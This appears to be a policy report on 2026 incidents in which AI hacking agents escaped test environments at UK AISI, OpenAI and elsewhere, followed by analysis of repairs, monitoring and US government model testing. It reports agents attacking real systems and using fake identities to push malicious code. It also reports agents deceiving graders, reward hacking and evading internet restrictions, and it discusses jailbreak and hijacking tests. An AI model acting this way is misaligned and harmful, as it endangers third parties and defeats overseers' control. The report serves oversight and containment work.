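These tests took place in an outside contractor's environments, so Anthropic relied on the contractor to isolate them. Irregular, the contractor whose configuration error had also put Meta's model on the internet, later said that its customers' disclosures all came from the same fault in one test scenario. OpenAI was another of those customers. Its model was wrongly told in its instructions that it had no internet access, and the target's made-up name happened to match that of a real website. The model attacked the real site, apparently still treating it as part of the exercise.

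In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, according to Reuters. Few details are public, so it is unclear whether the July review missed it or never covered it. TechRadar counts only two Anthropic incidents, presumably because it treats the three July cases as one.

### UK AISI's open connection

UK AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on two practice networks, to compare a new network with an older one. Virtual machines (simulated computers that keep a program apart from the rest of the system) separated the agents from the institute's other systems, and that separation held. AISI also gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a real attacker. Its *Incident Report* therefore says that the agents did not escape from a sandbox.

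The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. The institute had general security monitoring, but nothing designed to watch the test as it ran. On the morning of 28 July, the general monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The testing team started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour the institute had stopped every run and isolated the machines.

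The institute found 19 such actions in 10 of the runs. Most were part of one long effort in which an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent researched the volunteers who maintain the project and used several invented identities to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent people files and messages meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

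The maintainer rejected the code. One member of the public was suspicious of a file and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because somebody was careful.

### Why the rates can't be compared

| Operator | What it counted | Out of | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK AISI | 10 runs with unsanctioned actions | 122 runs | 8.2% |
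| Anthropic | 3 cases of models reaching real systems | More than 141,000 runs | About 0.002% |
| OpenAI | About 700 agents that joined the attack | About 1,200 agents on the message board | About 58% |

UK AISI's rate is nearly 4,000 times Anthropic's, mostly because all of its agents had an open connection. Most of Anthropic's runs presumably took place in closed environments, where an agent could not have reached anyone. If only 1,000 of the 141,000 runs had a way out, and each case was a single run, Anthropic's three cases would be a rate of 0.3%. If 30 had one, the rate would be 10%, higher than UK AISI's. A fair comparison would need the number of runs in which an agent had a way out, which is missing from SC Media's account.

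The operators also counted different things. UK AISI included actions that failed, while Anthropic counted three cases in which a model reached a real system, and one case may cover several runs. A team can read 122 transcripts closely, but reading 141,000 at ten minutes each would take one full-time reader about 12 years. Anthropic therefore almost certainly relied on automated searches for most of them, which can miss things.

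OpenAI's 58% includes only agents that had already found the message board. Those that stayed with their assigned tasks aren't in the total.

The 8% figure combines very different results. Mythos 5 accounted for 9 of the 10 runs, in 43 attempts (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other, in 35 attempts (3%). The other five models had no such runs in 44 attempts, though their true rate could still be about 6%. The runs also influenced each other, since one agent left public messages offering to collaborate and later agents found and reused its accounts. If the first agent had left nothing behind, the count might have been lower.

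### What the operators stopped

OpenAI stopped ExploitGym on 20 July. Its staff reported that by 23 July it had shut down everything that used the family of internal models responsible. It later found another checkpoint from the same family, which it shut down on 29 July. OpenAI probably doesn't have the short list of copies that RAND asks for at SL3, since it overlooked a running copy of a model it was urgently trying to switch off.

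A broader pause followed in August. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped the reinforcement learning that prepares its newest models for release, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, September 2026). Anthropic halted cybersecurity tests by outside parties and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, August 2026). UK AISI paused its most dangerous cyber tests for about two months.

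On 20 September, less than a month after OpenAI published its repair plan, an agent in a training run got around a restriction on internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the company also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. By December, UK AISI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI had either resumed training or finished that model before the pause.

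### The repairs

UK AISI promised to limit internet access and require a reason for granting any, to monitor tests while they run, and to redesign the tests on the assumption that a model may exceed its instructions. On 1 October, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it said it had made all three changes with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency. It also said it could resume most of its testing, which implies that some tests were still on hold, and called this work a first phase. In August it had also announced an outside review by METR and an audit of its past tests for similar behaviour that nobody had noticed.

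Monitoring during the run is probably the most urgent of the three, because reading the logs the next morning may be too late. UK AISI took an hour to stop its agents once it knew about them, but by then they had been active for up to three days. At Hugging Face, the agents went from running code on a single server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

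One easy improvement to test design is to tell the agent what it may not do. UK AISI had not told its agents what was off limits online, according to the legal news service Out-Law's account of the institute's technical report. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models attacked systems outside the task over 100 times less often when they ran with the instructions and software it uses for customers. A model can still ignore a written rule. A rule against touching real people and companies removes little of what testers need to measure on a practice network, though they may worry that it distorts their results because a real attacker would not set one.

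OpenAI first rebuilt the affected systems and initially cut off all outgoing connections from its test environments. Its longer-term plan uses several independent layers of defence and assumes that an agent will get through some of them. The company is also centralizing its incident response, which addresses the failure of May to July more directly than any new barrier would. It reportedly moved engineers to security work in August, which gives it the staff for a large effort.

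OpenAI plans to monitor its models' written reasoning as well. This looks promising because the agents wrote very openly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the automatic graders, although a training mistake like Anthropic's could make that reasoning less reliable. In October OpenAI described testing its monitoring systems against recorded and simulated incidents, including some in which agents tried to evade or disable the monitoring, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

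Irregular fixed its test scenario, notified the affected parties, and has described further work on documenting and rechecking its environments. SC Media's commentary proposes that every test leave a "receipt", a record of the software version, the configuration and the person who approved it. If a contractor later found a fault, its customers could look up which of their runs were affected. That might have greatly narrowed Anthropic's search through 141,000 runs.

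On 16 October three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for such incidents, which The Vanguard USA summarised in *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The agencies ask operators to plant decoys that reveal an agent outside its permitted area, and to check that monitoring, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting any agents. If OpenAI had done that check thoroughly on 7 July, it might have found the remaining weaknesses before the agents did.

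It is too early to say whether the repairs work. The September incident shows that OpenAI's were incomplete at that point. UK AISI's record is better but rests on less evidence. By December it was again testing powerful models with their safeguards off, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, and it has reported no new incident. The lack of reports is mildly encouraging, although the institute noticed nothing for the first days of the July incident. Nobody appears to have published an outside test of its new controls.

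### Carelessness or a new kind of attacker

Arguably, ordinary good practice would have prevented these events. OpenAI could have stopped a test on 27 June, when its own tool had flagged it, without any new science. Irregular left a connection open. UK AISI gave powerful hacking agents free access to the internet with nobody watching, days after announcing on its blog that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. Country News called the safeguards around such tests "lax". Bernard Montel of the security firm Tenable told TechRadar that calling the agents "rogue" is "a dangerous way of deflecting blame".

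This reading fits Irregular's cases best. It is less convincing for OpenAI, whose agents found previously unknown software flaws, so installing every available update would not have stopped them. After the company closed one way out, the agents found another within about a day. UK AISI's practice was also normal for the field. The institute had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models, and says it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. An open connection in a test environment used to be a minor fault because the models inside could not do much with it.

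Agents are harder to contain when many run at once and can communicate. Suppose an environment has three independent barriers that each stop 90% of attempts, so that one attempt in 1,000 gets through all three. If 1,200 agents try once each, and their attempts are independent, there is a 70% chance that at least one succeeds. That agent can then tell the others how, and the barriers no longer stop any of them. Human attackers can share methods too, but an operator doesn't usually put 1,200 of them inside its own systems. OpenAI's agents shared credentials and methods in this way, and agents that UK AISI ran on a different company's model did something similar on a smaller scale.

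The behaviour may have a fairly ordinary cause. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. The unsolved tasks are 22% of the total but made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded its models for similar tricks. For example, an agent that had to recreate a program without seeing it found a way to read the original, copied it, and got full credit. Probing of forbidden systems became more common during one of the training runs behind the prototype, even though nobody had tampered with that training.

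Broken tasks can't explain all of the misbehavior, because some of UK AISI's agents misbehaved even though they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly. The investigators also disagree about the aims of the agents at Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions, while METR thinks they mainly wanted to understand how the test's automatic scoring worked. If METR is right, keeping the answers off the internet would not have removed the agents' incentive to misbehave.

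It is also unclear how far the agents distinguished real targets from simulated ones. UK AISI describes its evidence as mixed, and in October it published a further study of why Mythos 5 acted as it did. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved fairly cautiously. What the agents understood and intended matters for how developers should train the next model, but much less for how they should contain it, because a company whose credentials are stolen has to replace them whatever the agent intended.

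The evidence fits poorly with a more cynical view, mentioned by Out-Law, that the incidents were a stunt to advertise how powerful the models are. Hugging Face went to law enforcement before anyone knew whose agents were involved, and UK AISI had no product to advertise and risked considerable embarrassment.

Ordinary good practice would probably have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI had several chances to stop the tests before it happened. But good practice as of early 2026 would not have prevented the agents' earlier escapes, because it aimed to keep the contents of a test environment inside without assuming that they would look for a way out. UK AISI now says that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

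### What testing the models can reveal

In September, UK AISI used a complete simulation to test how readily GPT-6 Astra attacks systems outside its task. With its cyber filters off, the model carried out an unrequested software supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web. The newer model was therefore more likely to do what had caused the July incident, so containment will have to improve to keep the risk from rising.

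Two things limited what a government tester could have learned this way before July. First, testing the public version would have revealed little. Sol misbehaved in one run in 35 at UK AISI. If a hundredfold reduction applied to that rate, it would be one in 3,500, and 122 runs would have had only a 3% chance of including even one case. Second, most of the attack on Hugging Face came from a prototype that OpenAI had deployed internally and never meant to release, so a tester who sees only models intended for release would not have received it.

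Testing a model also doesn't show whether a particular environment can contain it. That requires a security audit of the network, the alerts and how staff respond to them.

### The tester as a target

A government body that tests unreleased models also needs to be secure. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* explains that UK AISI gets access to models before release under voluntary agreements. UK AISI can run these models without the filters that protect everyone else. A thief there could learn what rivals are about to release, where their safeguards fail, and how the tests work, and might also get to use an unfiltered model.

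AISI had evidence before the July incident that its environments revealed more than intended. In April it reported that, despite its countermeasures, an open-source agent in one of its sandboxes had worked out the institute's name, inferred its operator's identity, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. Early in July AISI described using frontier models to look for configuration errors in its own research platform. This was the right kind of check, but it didn't lead the institute to reconsider the one connection it had opened deliberately.

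The risk from the models is growing, and the real network nearest to them during a test is the tester's own. In the December results, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved the institute's hardest practice network in every completed run, although its builders had not planted a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. The NCSC warned against reading too much into this, since the test provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

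Testers also depend on developers' trust. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers pending a US review, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Access resumed in October after talks between the two governments. No public evidence links the request to the July incident. But a serious leak from UK AISI would give any developer a good reason to refuse it access, and a voluntary agreement could not prevent the refusal.

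A tester can limit what an intruder could steal by holding less. Descriptions of UK AISI's arrangements mention access to models but not copies of their weights. If the model stays on the developer's servers and the tester's keys expire when the test ends, an intruder gains much less. But inspecting a model's internal signals for a backdoor requires much deeper access than a chat window provides. A government that wants its testers to look for tampering will therefore have to give them access that an intruder would want, and guard it about as well as the developer should.

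## US government testing of unreleased models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of UK AISI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers, often before release. In June 2026 President Trump gave the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, a leading part in judging how well new models can hack. The public documents on both programmes describe tests of models but contain very little about whether the government examines the companies that make them.

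### Five voluntary agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, the developer of the Grok models. This brought the number of developers with agreements to five, and Meta was not among them.

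By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The announcement doesn't break this number down, so it is unclear how many tests came early enough to affect a release. CAISI can't delay a model. It gives its findings to the developer, which decides whether to make what NIST calls "voluntary product improvements".

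Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. Specialists from other agencies can take part in the tests and comment on them through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes. The U.S. Department of Commerce says CAISI's mandate includes working with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies. This gives CAISI access to people who can judge whether a model's answer would help a weapons programme, which computer scientists often can't.

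The agreements also allow tests in classified environments, where testers can use secret knowledge, such as software flaws the public doesn't know about. But a classified network has no open connection to the internet, so the model probably has to run inside it, which means someone has to bring in the weights. CAISI's public work suggests a safer arrangement for ordinary tests. For a report in July 2026, it used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, so a dishonest tester could have misused the models but not simply copied the weights.

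### One evaluation in detail

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is a good guide to the agency's methods, although the model was already public when CAISI tested it. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, so it needed no agreement to test the model.

Most of the 21 pages are about what the model can do. These are some of the tests, with the scores of two American models for comparison.

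| Test | Task | What the score counts | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench | Turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks | Share of possible steps towards full control | 21.4% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive | Solve difficult hacking puzzles | Share solved | 39.3% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another programming language | Share of hidden checks passed | 41.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
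| SWE-Bench Verified | Repair reported faults in public software | Share of relevant checks passed | 75.3% | 81.0% | 89.6% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | Share correct | 91.4% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Solve advanced school mathematics problems | Share correct | 98.6% | 100% | 99.5% |

The three models score almost the same on the science and mathematics tests. Their scores differ much more on PortBench, the only test in the table that CAISI keeps private. Developers can train on public questions, by accident or on purpose, which makes a model look better than it is. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own uncontaminated software test.

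CAISI combines the results into a single scale using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together. On this scale, a model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. If one model solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), a model 400 points higher solves it about 91% of the time (10 to 1), and a model 200 points higher about 76%. GLM-5.2 scored roughly level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

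CAISI also tested the model's safeguards. It sent 30 openly malicious requests for hacking help to GLM-5.2 and tried 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. The model refused most of the requests, even with a jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for the same kind of work without mentioning malice, so a criminal could get help by leaving out the motive.

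Another test measured hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads. CAISI planted such instructions in simulated emails, calendar entries and documents. None of the 31 public attacks it tried worked on GLM-5.2, though attacks tailored to the model succeeded more often. Hijacking is also a risk inside AI developers, whose staff let agents read internal messages and code.

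The results depend on how the testers set up the model. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. On ExploitBench it scored 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9. A joint assessment that CAISI and UK AISI published later that month gives it 24% on the same benchmark and does not explain the difference. A difference of two or three points hardly matters in a general comparison, but here it would determine whether a government rule with a 23% threshold applied to the model.

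For the capability tests, CAISI switched off the filters around the American models but did not remove the refusals that developers had trained into them. This approach is reasonable for judging a released service, but it could underestimate what a thief could do with stolen weights, since CAISI did not test any model whose refusals had been trained away.

The report gives Z.ai's founding date, its founders' university, a short history of its models, its stock market listing and its 2025 revenue of $105 million. It also repeats some of the company's own test results. It does not cover who at Z.ai can change the training data, how the company guards unreleased models, or whether anyone has ever broken in. CAISI had only a downloaded file and public statements, so it had little way to find out.

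### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that added a separate, secret process. Much of the order concerns defending government networks and repairing software flaws. Section 3, on new models, gave the agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up two things.

One is a classified benchmarking process to measure models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian networks, share the work. They consult several other officials, including the head of NIST, but the order never mentions CAISI. The threshold depends only on hacking ability, so a model that was poor at hacking but very good at designing biological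 viruses would not reach it.

The order gives the final decision to the director of the NSA, in consultation with others, but its wording is ambiguous about what he decides. The sentence on his role follows a phrase about sharing assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote in a June letter that the director decides when to share the assessments. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, thinks he decides which models are covered. The second reading seems more natural, because the order uses the word "determination" and "determine" refers to the threshold.

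The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for dealing with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the developer can help choose. These partners would get the model early, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure such as power and water systems.

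The 30 days are a maximum, and the government would count them back from the model's release to partners. The window may therefore open well after the developer's staff have started using the model. If a 30-day window had ended on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it would have opened 12 days after internal use began. For GPT-4, it would have opened about five months after. The prototype behind most of the attack on Hugging Face would have had no window, since OpenAI never planned to release it. OpenAI could have asked the NSA about the prototype, but the order would not have required this.

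Section 3 also rules out using its provisions to create a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model. This limits what agencies can do under the order, but Congress could still pass a licensing law, or a president could sign a different order. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, says the framework could become the basis for more substantial oversight, and advises developers to consider the 30 days when they plan a release.

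### Protecting a model in government hands

The order requires government access to the models developers submit to be subject to "appropriate" rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Including insider risk is sensible. Edward Snowden, a contractor, took a huge number of secret files from the NSA in 2013, so a developer might reasonably ask who will have access to its unreleased model.

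The order's effect depends on what the agencies count as appropriate, which the order leaves to the framework. The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court. If a model leaked from an agency, the developer could not sue for a breach of the order, although a separate contract might give it a claim.

A developer can hold a model for months before the government sees it and for years afterwards, but the order has no rule on insider risk for that time. It mentions insider risk only once, for the 30 days when the government holds the model.

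### The unpublished framework

The agencies apparently met their deadline. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that officials would discuss it with industry the next day, but gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). The White House would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). Two days later, members of Congress were calling the administration's approach "ad-hoc" (Tucker, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, 2026).

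The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It still appeared to be unpublished in early December. Some kind of review was probably running by September, since the White House asked that month for new models to be kept from British testers.

It is unknown whether the framework covers developers' internal security. It could be a few pages on how to schedule an NSA test, or include detailed questions about how developers guard their weights. The order gives some reason to expect a narrow document, because it requires only arrangements to classify models, share them and choose partners. But agencies sometimes add more than an order requires, and companies may have asked for more.

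Secrecy also causes trouble for the companies. Whitford (2026) reports in *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* that in July, before the framework was finished, technology companies and policy groups were worried about a lack of transparency, and civilian and intelligence agencies seemed poorly coordinated. A large developer whose staff hold security clearances can presumably get an explanation, but a start-up might have trouble finding out whether its model is covered and whom to ask.

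### The reported pause in publication

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* notes that the Journal relied on unnamed sources and describes a fight inside the White House over who reviews the most powerful models.

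Members of both parties took the report seriously. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) contains a letter asking the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked the Commerce Department why CAISI had been stopped from publishing assessments and why it had removed documents about its agreements with companies. Both letters refer to press reports and neither cites a written instruction, so they show that the claim worried members of Congress but aren't independent evidence for it.

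CAISI's GLM-5.2 report is dated 8 July, and on 23 July CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), so either the pause was short or it did not cover everything. Both reports concern Chinese models, which would fit a restriction on findings about American ones, but such a restriction can't have been complete, because the GLM-5.2 report also gives hacking scores for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Khanna complains that the reports no longer cover political content, which is a separate kind of test.

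CAISI also had three leaders in about three months. The administration removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over in April. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July, and the head of NIST took over temporarily. Khanna writes in one paragraph of his letter that Fall resigned and in another that he was "ousted". An agency with that much turnover might publish less even if nobody told it to publish less.

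The Kimi K3 report is an example of what the public would lose. The two institutes tested the Chinese model before its developer published the weights. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and that it took over a practice network of about 20 machines in one of ten attempts. The best American models had succeeded in six or seven. With only ten attempts, the true rate could be below 1% or as high as 45%, but the report was still a useful warning. In August, according to Khanna, the same model escaped a test environment run by a third party and reached the open internet.

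Publication also lets others check the government's results against other measurements. In an earlier report, CAISI found that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models and that the gap was growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* compared this with an index from the company Artificial Analysis, in which the gap had stayed roughly constant, and suggested that CAISI probably has a political agenda. CAISI may well be right, since it uses private tests that nobody can train for.

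### Which methods answer which questions

A model evaluation can answer only some questions about a developer. Penetration tests, in which hired attackers try to break into the company, and audits of its records and controls can answer others. Continuous monitoring would give an outsider a permanent view of certain logs or systems, or put an inspector inside the company.

In the table, "documented" means CAISI's publications or the executive order show the government using the method for that question. "Unknown" means the method could help, but these public documents do not show whether the government uses it. The secret framework might include any of these methods.

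| Question | Model evaluation | Penetration test | Audit | Continuous monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can the model attack networks? | Documented | Little help | Little help | Could reveal real attacks; unknown |
| Do its safeguards hold? | Documented | Could test whether an intruder can switch them off; unknown | Could check which staff can switch them off; unknown | Could catch failures in use; unknown |
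| Could an employee copy the weights? | No help | Could try it with an employee's login; unknown | Could check permissions and past incidents; unknown | Could catch an attempt; unknown |
| Was training tampered with? | Finds crude changes only; unknown | Could show how easy tampering would be; unknown | Could check data records and approvals; unknown | Could catch unauthorized changes; unknown |
| What is running internally today? | No help | Little help | Gives a list for one date; unknown | The best method; unknown |

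Both documented uses are in the first column. They are valuable because a government that has to defend hospitals and power stations needs to know what the next model can do to them.

The government does some research on hidden triggers, which tests of a model's answers usually miss. A list of projects that NIST (2026) presented at a January workshop includes TrojAI, a series of challenges that test software for detecting planted behaviour in models. The list does not mention anyone running such software on a frontier model before release. In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) similarly warns that Chinese open-weight models can differ in ways "ordinary evaluations may not detect".

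The question about internal use is the hardest to answer with a periodic test, because the answer changes every week. A developer can start a new checkpoint the day after the tester leaves. In July, OpenAI overlooked a running copy of a model it was trying to shut down, so a government that asked for a list of running models might have received a wrong one from honest staff.

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a voluntary accord with the White House in which six technology companies agreed to internal controls and outside audits. The companies are due to hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will choose the auditors and presumably pay them. The auditors' stated task is to monitor "model safety", which may or may not include checking who can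 copy the model weights.

### NIST's advice on secure development

NIST has written a good deal about the questions that CAISI can't answer with its tests. SP 800-218A, published in 2024, extends NIST's general advice on secure software development to generative AI and other powerful general-purpose models. In it, NIST recommends that developers protect weights and training data against unauthorized access and changes, and check the integrity of data before training on it. These measures address much of what went wrong, or could have gone wrong, in the cases of theft and tampering.

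NIST is also preparing overlays for AI systems. An overlay adapts the controls in SP 800-53, the catalogue behind the SL3 and SL5 documents, to a particular kind of system. NIST lists overlays for agents, large language models, prediction and classification. For example, the catalogue has rules for limiting what a user account may do. An overlay for agents can apply them to a program that acts on its own and may try hundreds of commands in an hour.

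*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), published as a preliminary draft in December 2025, is a broader document that helps any organisation that builds or uses AI to manage its cybersecurity. According to the National Law Review, it advises organisations to keep an inventory of their models, agents, access keys and datasets, to check training data as rigorously as software, and to examine their suppliers. A developer that followed this advice would have a much better chance of answering the last question in the table.

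In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued ten practices for incidents in training and testing, which come closest to covering the events of that summer. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* groups them under preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting, and the reporting steps include telling the government. CAISI wrote much of the guidance under a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after Trump told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

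Nobody appears to check whether frontier developers follow NIST's guidance on protecting models. NIST writes standards and does measurement research, but it doesn't regulate AI companies. Its guidance can become binding when a law or government contract refers to it, and customers can ask for proof that a developer follows it. Otherwise, a developer can adopt all, some or none of it, even if its website says it takes NIST guidance seriously. The government has detailed advice on how to protect a model and detailed tests of what a model can do, but no public process that connects them.

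A confidential reporting system would be fairly easy to build. CAISI already has agreements with five developers and renegotiated two of those agreements without new legislation. It could ask each company which of NIST's recommendations it follows, and then check a few of the answers. A company could refuse or exaggerate, but a false written statement to a federal agency carries legal risks, so the answers would probably be more careful than a blog post.

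### The case for secret and voluntary tests

Some critics underestimate the case for classified tests. If the NSA published its hardest hacking tasks, developers could train on them, and the scores would soon mean little. Some tasks may use unpatched flaws in real systems. Criminals might also use a detailed report on a new model's abilities to decide which model to use and what to ask it. Officials argue that publishing certain findings could expose sensitive information about frontier systems, according to Catenaa's *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns*. Senator Ted Budd wants the government to publish more, but he too praises the NSA's expertise and supports its role.

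Testing only for hacking ability also has advantages. Hacking ability is easier to measure than most dangers, because an attack on a practice network either works or doesn't. Measuring it is also urgent, since the models of 2026 have broken into real organisations. An agency would probably do a poor job if it had to assess every risk within 30 days.

Voluntary participation makes cooperation easier. CAISI's testers get versions of a model without filters and can ask the developer how to run it well. Such advice can change a score noticeably, as Z.ai's prompt showed. Under a legal duty, a cautious company might hand over only what the law requires and have its lawyers answer the testers' questions. But when testing is voluntary, a developer with something to hide can stay away, or stop taking part after a bad result. The five companies that signed have good commercial reasons to stay on good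 terms with the US government, but those reasons could change.

Most of these arguments justify keeping the test questions secret, but not the results. PortBench is private, but CAISI has already published what it measures, how it scores answers and how each model did. A few weeks after a model's release, the NSA could similarly publish, for example, whether the model was covered and in which broad areas it was strong, leaving out anything that would help an attacker. The exact threshold may be worth hiding, because a developer that knew it might tune a model to score just below it.

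### The case for published criteria and outside assessors

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan Liu accepts that the benchmark should stay classified but objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no one outside the agency to catch its errors. The two ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2 show how easily such an error could arise. A 23% threshold would have covered the model based on its score in the joint assessment, but not based on its score in CAISI's own report. The discrepancy is visible because both documents are public. In a classified process, a developer might learn only that its model was covered.

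Liu proposes using federally funded research centres, non-profit organisations that work mainly for one government sponsor. She names four, including MITRE's national security centre and MIT Lincoln Laboratory. The centres already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. The agencies would still make the final decision. The government already approves cloud services in a similar way. Outside assessors examine a service before officials authorise it.

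She also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, the organisations that get a powerful model before everyone else. The order doesn't specify how they qualify, so a bank or hospital network that is left out can't tell whether it failed a security requirement or just lacked connections. Publishing the criteria would help attackers very little, so this half of the proposal is easier to accept than the other.

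The assessors would not be fully independent, because the centres Liu names work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would have no financial reason to please a developer, but they might hesitate to tell their sponsor that its test is flawed. Their assessments would also take time, and the government has at most 30 days with each model. The Federation of American Scientists calls the extra cost manageable because the contracts and facilities already exist. That is plausible, but it is less certain that the assessments would fit within the 30 days. It might be better for the assessors to examine the benchmark once or twice a year and repeat only a sample of the individual tests.

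Even then, the research centres would be checking a test of hacking ability. They could also look for theft and tampering if their task were wider, since they have cyber specialists with security clearances and no rival product to sell. A 30-day visit might just be long enough for the lightest of the four levels of audit that Brundage and colleagues propose, provided the developer had its records ready on the first day.

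## Government tests of effects on society

A societal impact here means an effect across many people or institutions, such as a shift in public opinion or a fall in hiring. It is harder to test for than hacking ability because it depends on how many people use a model, how often, and what they would have done without it, none of which a government tester knows before the model is released.

| Effect | What a test can measure | What it can't measure |
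| --- | --- | --- |
| Persuasion | How far one conversation moves a person's opinion | How far opinion moves across a country |
| Dependence on chatbots | Whether a model encourages an emotional bond | How many people come to rely on it over the years |
| Employment | Whether a model can do a task from somebody's job | Whether employers then hire fewer people |
| Concentration of power | Whether a model favours one party or company | Who gets the best models and what they do with them |

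NIST, UK AISI and CAISI have each tried to measure something of this kind.

### ARIA's meal plans and TV spoilers

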